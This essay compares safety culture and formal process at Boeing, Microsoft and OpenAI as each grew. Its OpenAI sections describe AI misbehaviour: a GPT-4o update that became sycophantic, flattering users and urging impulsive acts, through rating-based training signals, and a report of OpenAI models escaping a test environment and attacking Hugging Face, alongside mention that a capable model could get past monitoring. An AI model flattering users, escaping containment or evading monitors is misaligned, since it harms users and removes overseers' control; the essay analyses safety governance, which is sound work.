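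### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA allows some of a manufacturer's employees, known as authorised representatives, to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The representatives were supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing employed them. In 2013, one of them approved the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim.

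Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had the results in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, so its managers had reason to doubt the representatives' independence. The answers do not prove that anyone approved an unsafe design because of pressure.

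The FAA might not have caught the flaw even if it had kept the work for itself. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff analysed MCAS in detail for the first time. Their draft report criticised some of the assumptions behind the design but found no violation of the rules. In a survey of FAA safety staff, drafted in 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Delegation removed a check on Boeing, but probably not a very strong one.

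The FAA also failed to act on its own risk assessment. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later.

### Which explanation fits best

The House report's harsher judgements, such as a "culture of concealment", deserve some caution because Democratic staff wrote it with hindsight about which emails mattered. Boeing's internal records are stronger evidence, and they most clearly support the explanation based on pilot training. They connect the wish to avoid simulator training with the rejected airspeed reading and the way employees planned to describe MCAS. Competition from Airbus explains why Boeing modified an old aircraft and had little time,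 and delegation helps explain why the flaw survived certification.

The merger is much harder to connect to any one decision. It may have made managers more responsive to the other pressures. Problems with Boeing's previous airliner, the 787, give this idea some support. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions. Both the company's authorised representatives and the FAA had missed critical deficiencies. The 787 was a new design, begun years before the A320neo appeared. The similar failures therefore suggest a problem that went beyond the MAX, but they do not show that the merger caused it.

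### What employees told the 2024 panel

In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification and ordered a study by a panel of outside experts. According to The Air Current, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted seven surveys. By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised its safety work and set up a formal safety management system.

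The panel nevertheless found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers on safety culture, as Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Employees who checked the company's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused staff. Aviation News reports that the panel called Boeing's implementation of its safety culture "inadequate and confusing". The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

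The reorganisation had given employees doing delegated FAA work more protection, but the company could still retaliate through their salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs, according to an extract from the panel's report published by Patient Safety Learning. That risk makes a written promise of independence less reassuring to reviewers.

The panel's evidence is better than the recollections about the merger because the panel questioned employees at several sites about current conditions. But it had no comparable survey from before 1997, so it cannot show when the gap between managers and workers opened. Boeing was also adding and revising safety processes in response to criticism, and the constant revisions made the system harder to follow, which complicates the case for professionalization.

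### The missing bolts on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel filling an opening for an exit the airline did not need, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. CBS News reports that 177 people were on board and eight suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the plug during a repair in September 2023, and someone had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Michigan Public (2025) reports that even one bolt could have prevented the accident.

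Boeing had a procedure for removing parts. But nobody properly documented the door plug's removal, so quality control staff never inspected the plug after it was reinstalled, according to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*. The inspection depended on a record made by the people whose work it was meant to check. Without that record, the aircraft left Boeing uninspected, whereas under SUBSAFE's rules a missing record would have held up certification.

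The NTSB found that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not mainly blame the workers themselves. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), it also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with its process for removing parts. Boeing's safety management system was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight. In the two years before the blowout, it was inadequate and did not identify and reduce risks in advance.

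Boeing had received warnings about the same factory years earlier. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, wrote to the head of the 737 programme about exhausted staff and declining quality. When they met, Pierson said the military would stop production in such conditions. By his account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." After the Lion Air crash Pierson took his concerns to Boeing's chief executive, its lawyers and every member of its board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board never replied. Pierson had escalated his concerns to the top of the company without getting production stopped. His warnings do not explain the crashes, because they were about assembly and he knew nothing of the flaws in MCAS.

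### Prosecution and reform

After the crashes, Boeing said MCAS would use both sensors and would no longer activate repeatedly. In January 2020, the company recommended the simulator training it had tried hard to avoid. By then the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and the Justice Department deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to implement an adequate compliance and ethics programme. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the department's request, over the objections of victims' families, after Boeing reached a new agreement worth $1.1 billion. Part of that sum was for compliance and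 safety, so the remedy again included more formal process.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, and said in September 2024 that it was tracking each one. In June 2025 the NTSB credited Boeing and the FAA with better training and processes but wanted both to improve how they identify manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025). In its final report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on safety culture at Boeing's airliner division, so it evidently did not think the earlier review and the reforms that followed had settled the matter.

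### One company without a comparison

Boeing's history is good evidence that a company can have extensive safety procedures and still have a weak safety culture. People carried out many of the required steps, but those who approved designs were under pressure to protect the schedule, and those who represented the regulator were paid by Boeing. At an AI lab, the number of reviews a model goes through would matter less than who can delay it and what happens to their careers if they do.

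Boeing's case alone does not show how common this is. Investigators examined Boeing so closely because its aircraft had failed, and the committee did not search Airbus's records for similar emails. Airbus faced the same competition, so a comparison might have shown whether commercial pressure usually has these effects or whether Boeing handled it unusually badly. No one can test whether the MAX programme would have had a worse result with fewer procedures.

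Boeing's procedures did at least produce records. Investigators used employees' minutes, test results and problem reports to reconstruct the decisions about MCAS, but they still do not know who reinstalled the door plug.

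## Did Microsoft's formal security process work, and did it last?

Microsoft was already very large when it made security a formal part of writing software, so its records can be used to compare results before and after the change, which isn't possible with Boeing's. The harm came from attackers rather than accidents, but like a growing AI lab, Microsoft had to decide how much to rely on a few careful specialists.

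In July 2001 a self-copying program, or worm, called Code Red began infecting Windows computers. It infected more than 300,000 in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, struck the same year, and some customers reconsidered using Microsoft's web server. At the time, a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, advised product groups one by one. Michael Howard, one of its engineers, writes in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". He and a colleague kept hearing the same questions, so they wrote a book. In December 2001 Howard explained security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, at a two-hour meeting and gave him a copy of the book.

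On 15 January 2002 Gates emailed all employees about a new priority he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. The Register, a technology news site, printed the memo with a warning that it might be "another PR smokescreen".

Microsoft then stopped work on Windows, its main product. In the last week of January, about four people trained the 8,500 who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions in a 950-seat room, according to CODE Magazine. From 1 February everyone looked for security flaws, and one developer had to sign off on each file in Windows. Howard and Lipner (2003) report in *Inside the Windows security push* that this took two months. Howard did not expect a single halt to be enough. He said in a news story reposted by Information Security News that if the company did "February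 and February alone, the initiative would fizzle out".

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft turned the emergency effort into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it works. Engineers take security training every year, because new graduates seldom know how to write secure code and attackers keep finding new methods. When a team starts planning a product, the central security team assigns it an adviser, nicknamed a "security buddy", who stays until release and tells managers early if security work is falling behind.

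During design, the team builds a threat model. For each component, engineers list what an attacker might want, such as customers' passwords, and how they could reach it. The engineers estimate the risk and choose a defence, such as encryption. They also look for features to switch off, since a feature that is not running is harder to attack. Microsoft later advised that a feature be off by default if fewer than 80% of users use it.

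While writing code, developers follow rules meant to prevent common mistakes. Microsoft banned some old functions in the C programming language, including one that copies text without checking whether it fits in the memory set aside for it. If the text overflows that memory, an attacker can exploit the error to take control of the program. Scanning tools search the code for known kinds of error, and testers use a method called fuzzing, which feeds the program malformed data to see whether it breaks. Once the features are complete, the team reviews the code again, including code from earlier versions, before a Final Security Review. After release, engineers fix the flaws that outsiders report, investigate the causes and update the tools so that similar mistakes are less likely.

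The security team considered threat modelling the most valuable of these steps. It had less faith in asking experts to attack the finished product. If the experts found many flaws, the earlier stages had failed, and the product team was supposed to revisit those stages as well as fix the flaws. An AI lab that discovers serious problems only when it tests a finished model could likewise revisit the earlier stages of its work as well as fix the problems.

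### Who could stop a release

Microsoft says it made the SDL mandatory in 2004. Lipner and Howard attribute the decision to the SDL's early benefits, but the limited number of security specialists also mattered. David Weston, who began his career at Microsoft looking for flaws in Windows, had assumed that a company could hire enough security engineers to make its products secure, but he came to think there would never be enough. Microsoft kept its central security team small and left most of the work to product teams, so it needed a rule that applied to all of them.

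The rule covered software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in organisations. Some stand-alone programs, such as games for very young children, were exempt. Naraine (2005) reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that Howard said the rule applied to about 90% of products.

*Phase 5*, Microsoft's guidance on releases, told teams to schedule the Final Security Review four to six weeks before shipping. The adviser checked the threat models, the test results and any security problems that the team had postponed or dismissed. A team that could not meet a requirement had to ask the adviser for an exception. If the adviser thought the risk was tolerable and granted one, the team had to record the problem and fix it in the next release.

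If the adviser and the team could not agree, the product could not ship until the team complied or executives decided otherwise. The adviser and the team wrote a joint report for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security. The executives could still approve the release for commercial reasons, but they would know what risk they were accepting. At Boeing, by contrast, the engineer who approved MCAS did not know that it relied on one sensor. Lipner and Howard report that the review significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

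Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, attributes the SDL's success largely to a team that focused on helping developers rather than measuring compliance. This fits Adler and Borys's idea of enabling rules. However, Lipner helped create the process and may remember it favorably. Microsoft also measured compliance. Howard told Naraine that the company tracked training "all the way up to the vice presidents".

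### Did the number of vulnerabilities fall?

Microsoft issues security bulletins when it fixes flaws. The table compares similar products developed with and without parts of the SDL and lists the company's yearly totals.

| Comparison | Before | After | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, serious flaws in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% | Microsoft |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, period not stated | 62 | 24 | 61% | Naraine |
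| SQL Server 2000, 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 | 77% | Microsoft |
| All Microsoft products, 2002 and 2004 | 72 | 45 | 38% | Naraine |

Windows Server 2003 did much better than Windows 2000 on either count, though the size of the improvement seems to depend on the period and the severity of the flaws included. The new version of Microsoft's web server needed only one security bulletin in its first two years. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it was too early for conclusive claims.

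People find flaws only when they look for them, and a new server system is a less attractive target than an established one because it has fewer users. Severity is also hard to compare, because Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000 and graded those bulletins afterwards, when it had an interest in the result. Some improvement was also likely after a year as bad as 2001. Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). But Microsoft had not yet released Windows Server 2003, the first version developed with most of the SDL.

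Later counts are hard to compare with these because between 2011 and early 2022 Microsoft paid outside researchers more than $40 million in rewards for security work, which encouraged them to report flaws.

The independent evidence is mostly expert opinion, but it is favourable. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported after ten years that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become harder to compromise. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) also credited Microsoft with reducing vulnerabilities in its operating systems. James Forshaw, a researcher who won one of Microsoft's security prizes, wrote in 2022 that exploitable bugs were "definitely harder" to find than 20 years earlier, though there were more places to look. The SDL probably made Windows more secure, but the bulletins can't show by how much.

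### The stolen key

In 2014 Microsoft broke up its central Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff to other divisions, but the SDL remained in force. The reorganisation is difficult to connect to any later failure.

Nine years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a US panel of government and industry members that investigated major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

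Exchange Online let people in if they presented a token signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. The hackers had somehow obtained a key made in 2016 and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. That year, after a large cloud outage, it also stopped replacing keys by hand, although it had no automatic system ready. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to get into company and government email too.

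The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had stolen the key, then found that it had no evidence for an essential part of that explanation. The company corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board, and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

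The Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and wrote that the company had "drifted away" from the ethos of Gates's memo. It accepted that each failing might be understandable in isolation. Hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were, but the Board also had a comparison with competitors, which the investigators of Boeing lacked. Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections against stolen or forged credentials that Microsoft did not. Google had redesigned its identity system after a 2009 hacking campaign that involved the group that later attacked Microsoft. The Board learned of these protections from the competitors themselves, but their existence makes it hard to argue that nobody could have prevented the intrusion.

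### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. Microsoft (2024) promised weekly oversight by executives, a governance body of deputy chief information security officers, and pay for senior leaders based partly on security. CIO Dive reported that one of the deputies is responsible for business applications and that Microsoft had linked employees' performance reviews to security.

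Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says the company assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. By April 2025 they had worked on it for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), or about 31,000 years of labour in total. But Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* notes that, unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not halt development of its main products. The Board had recommended that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

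Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. CIO Dive counted 28 objectives in 2025, so if the total has not changed, this summary does not cover ten of them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of user-device pairs at the company now have a phishing-resistant login method, and that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed mandatory security training.

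The login figure reflects a real change to Microsoft's systems, whereas the training figure mainly shows that people took a course. Neither tracks how often attackers still succeed, and Microsoft chose and measured both. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, September 2026) reported that company leaders said they were seeing results. Microsoft is also changing the people in charge and reorganising its cybersecurity business (PYMNTS, *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul*, 2026), which may test how much of the programme depends on those who started it.

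The initiative did not prevent another serious failure in July 2025. Hackers attacked SharePoint Server, document-sharing software that organisations run on their own computers, through flaws that Microsoft's update of 8 July had only partly fixed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attacks appeared to have escalated because of the incomplete fixes. Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft fix targets attacks on SharePoint zero day* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft SharePoint attack now sees victim count rises to 400 organizations* reported up to 400 targets, including the US nuclear weapons agency.

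### Decay, or a process built for boxed software?

When the SDL began, Microsoft released products every two to three years, and a final review suited that schedule. Its cloud services can now change several times a day, according to its own history of the process. Microsoft also runs these services, whereas customers used to install and run its software. Several of the failures in 2023 arose from running a service or a corporate network, and a review of new code would probably have missed them.

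| Failure the Board identified | Would a review of new software have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Organisations' email accepted a key meant for consumers | Probably, because this was a flaw in the software |
| Nothing warned staff that a key was too old | Perhaps, if the threat model had included a stolen key |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft | Perhaps, if designers had planned for an investigation |
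| Staff stopped replacing keys by hand | No, because they decided this while the service was running |
| Staff let a compromised laptop from an acquired company onto the network | No, because the laptop was not part of a product |

The laptop is a direct example of growth bringing in a weakness, since it came with a company that Microsoft had bought.

Microsoft did adapt the SDL to the cloud to some extent. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, writes that the cloud platform used the SDL from the beginning and extended it to cover operations. Lipner describes later versions in which teams could meet some requirements after release. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes central tools that track whether each online service has had its reviews.

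The SDL was harder to apply to older systems. Under Microsoft's 2012 guidance, updates to an existing product had to meet current SDL requirements only for their new features. Howard's *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* had advised developers to fix old code first. The Board found that Microsoft had not done enough to rebuild its old identity systems, despite attacks in 2009 and 2011 that showed how hackers targeted such systems.

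There is also evidence of decay. Gates's memo included "global Web services", so the priority he set applied to the cloud even where the procedures did not fit it. Microsoft put keeping the service running ahead of security when it stopped replacing keys after an outage. No change in technology forced it to charge extra for important security logs or to leave a public statement uncorrected for six months. The SharePoint attacks also count against the view that the SDL simply did not suit the cloud, because customers run SharePoint Server on their own machines, like the products the SDL was designed for. The SDL's response stage already told engineers to look for the cause behind a reported flaw, but one bad patch cannot show that this stage had declined across the company.

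Microsoft's procedures for writing new code seem to have lasted better than its willingness to put security first when no procedure required it. AI labs also run most of their products as online services, so a thorough review of each new model would leave a similar gap. Staff might later give the model access to more tools, or turn off a monitor that was slowing the service down, without releasing anything that a review board had to approve.

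## What happened to safety at OpenAI as it grew?

OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher there who later worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, was uneasy because the non-profit status had been part of what attracted him. He wrote at the time that he had come round to the idea. He said the company had taken many steps to stay focused on its mission, and he was reassured that so many colleagues had raised the same concern, since "ultimately this is a matter of culture". Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article about his resignation five years later, quotes the passage.

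OpenAI has since added a lot of formal process but has lost many of the colleagues Brundage was relying on. Four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had 29 authors at OpenAI, only five of whom still worked there in October 2024.

| Period | Growth | New formal process | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | For-profit arm; about 150 staff in October 2020; ChatGPT in November 2022 | Release reviews shared with Microsoft | Several people leave to found Anthropic |
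| 2023 | 770 staff in November | First Preparedness Framework; Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI starts the Superalignment team |
| 2024 | 1,700 staff by October | Safety and Security Committee of the board | OpenAI closes Superalignment and the AGI readiness team, and starts a mission alignment team |
| 2025 and 2026 | More than 3,000 staff by mid-2025; advertising in ChatGPT | Revised Preparedness Framework; new grounds for blocking a launch; a framework for Californian and European law | OpenAI closes mission alignment and puts safety under research |

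One early formal check was a joint board with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, that was meant to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The board gave little protection because Microsoft could bypass it. OpenAI's informal norms would probably not have stopped the test either, because they did not apply to Microsoft's staff.

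### The departures of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the work. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

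Leike complained about processes as well as culture, so he was not just an early employee who disliked bureaucracy. The broken pledge is better evidence than his general complaint, because keeping it would have taken scarce chips away from products.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) argued that the resignations were evidence for his title's claim. He thought it implausible that OpenAI had closed the team because its work had become unnecessary and that its leaders were just trying to stay relevant, since both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. Even if people at OpenAI honestly disagreed about the danger, he thought it irresponsible to close such a team ten months after starting it. His argument partly assumes that OpenAI was the best place to do safety research, so that nobody who cared about it would leave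 without a grave reason. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he may have given up less by leaving than Salib assumed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described colleagues "individually giving up" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Given OpenAI's headcounts in November 2023 and October 2024, his figures imply a fall from about 4% of staff to about 1%. But they leave out anyone OpenAI hired for this work in the meantime and people working on the safety of existing models. Kokotajlo also said that some former members of Superalignment had joined other teams where they could do similar research.

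He suggested that norms can weaken even among people who stay, because what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most of its staff think and on their incentives. He was therefore not surprised when staff at AI companies concluded that their own company winning the race would be good for humanity. During the same months, OpenAI hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer.

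In October 2024 Brundage resigned as senior adviser for artificial general intelligence (AGI) readiness. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company split up his team, and some of its projects went to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 OpenAI closed that team too. Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July.

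Brundage was careful not to blame OpenAI. He wrote that neither it nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this. He wanted more independence and found the company's limits on what he could publish too restrictive, although he had helped write some of them. In his farewell message to staff, he said some colleagues were sad to lose someone who was willing to raise concerns, which suggested to him that they thought only certain people could take that risk. He told them that speaking up is less risky than people assume and that they had a duty to do it. If staff rely on one senior colleague to voice their doubts, the informal norm of raising concerns can disappear when that person leaves.

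### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. That version gave a Preparedness team the job of testing models, forecasting risks and reporting to a new Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. The team would also run safety drills and help arrange outside audits.

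The new procedure came under pressure within months. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the Preparedness team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests but accepted that the timing was tight. Staff did therefore carry out the procedure, but it is harder to believe that managers would have weighed a worrying result carefully once they had set the launch date and planned the party.

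OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. OpenAI defines two levels of danger for each. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

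Before a release, staff run automated tests that approximate these abilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has reached one of the levels or asks for slower checks, such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model. If the model has reached a level, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major releases. OpenAI (2025) describes both bodies.

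This gives OpenAI assigned roles and a written record, which the early company would have found hard to sustain. Any employee may report a suspected breach or ask for a summary of the test results. However, the advisory group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and it lacks the veto that the US Navy's technical authority has under SUBSAFE, so it cannot stop a release. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which allows concern about the schedule to influence its safety advice.

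OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. Under the first version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it could address the problem through its rules on model behavior and its ban on political campaigning. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for society to act does not excuse OpenAI from measuring the danger.

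OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" and applies to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI commits to less on manipulation than on the other categories. It calls its approach exploratory and would rather monitor models after release than test them for manipulation beforehand.

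The revised Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Barkett and colleagues treat policy changes that follow a rival's release as a sign of drift, and this clause permits such changes in advance. But OpenAI must show that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Without a written rule, a lab under pressure could make the same change without telling anyone.

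OpenAI wrote that it also made the revision because it could now improve and release models more often than ever and needed tests that would keep up. Automated tests let the same number of reviewers handle more releases, and the company promised periodic deeper checks to confirm that the tests were still valid.

### The sycophancy episode

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

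In one stage of training, a model writes answers, automated signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, much as the separate decisions that made the *Herald of Free Enterprise* unsafe had looked reasonable to the people making them.

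The update then went through OpenAI's normal checks.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of quality | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No test covered sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
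| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of that research had become part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The people deciding on the launch therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against good figures, and they went ahead on the basis of the figures. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

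Within two days of the full release, staff could see something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Individual employees offered narrower explanations. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a model designer mentioned the original standing instructions, while the head of model behaviour said the company had not been nuanced enough in using feedback.

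The testers' concern reached the people who could stop the launch, so escalation worked, but the concern carried little weight under the rules of the time. Only certain safety tests could block a release, and OpenAI used its measurements of problems such as deception mostly to track progress. As before the *Challenger* launch, the people with doubts lacked the numbers to support them. OpenAI did have plenty of user ratings, because it had a mass-market product. Growth influenced the decision through those ratings, and this had little to do with whether new employees cared about safety.

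OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial had gone well. It added sycophancy to its release tests, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Small updates were a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which applies to them only if the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. This model had become more flattering but not more dangerous in the framework's terms.

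This is probably the best evidence for professionalization at OpenAI. A week after the failed release, the company published a detailed, unflattering account of it and made testers' informal judgement part of a formal process. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the new rule depends on managers deciding that a tester's unease is serious enough. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could point to a popular model that OpenAI had held back because its testers disliked how it behaved.

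### Safety under research

Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left OpenAI in July 2026 as it merged its safety and research organisations. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that the chief research officer told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in a new post, vice-president of research and safety. Stan writes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

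In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different senior people within existing teams now handle different risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The disagreement is partly about whether people arranged this way are still a team.

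Embedding safety staff in other teams can spread responsibility. A researcher who helps train a model can change it, whereas someone in a separate department may only be able to write a report about it. Microsoft's security advisers worked closely with product teams from the start. A lab that leaves safety to one department also risks teaching everyone else that safety is not their problem, as Westrum noticed in bureaucratic organisations.

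However, Microsoft's advisers belonged to a central security team and could take disputes to an executive responsible for security. At OpenAI, disputes between safety and research now go to Glaese, who is responsible for both. She may settle them well, and faster than two rival departments would. But she must also deliver research, and SUBSAFE deliberately separates that duty from responsibility for safety.

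Dividing the work by type of risk also makes it easier to miss how risks combine. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and so weaken its control over every other risk. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still put it together if they have the time and staff. The Frontier Governance Framework lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, so outsiders could at least ask whether anyone holds that post and what authority comes with it.

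OpenAI has meanwhile strengthened oversight at the top. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment research, joined the board of its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and the Safety and Security Committee. He wrote then that the acceleration of AI carried a serious risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports both the appointment and the statement, and describes the committee as having the final say on safety decisions. A director with his views is unlikely to approve decisions casually, but he depends on what staff below him choose to send him.

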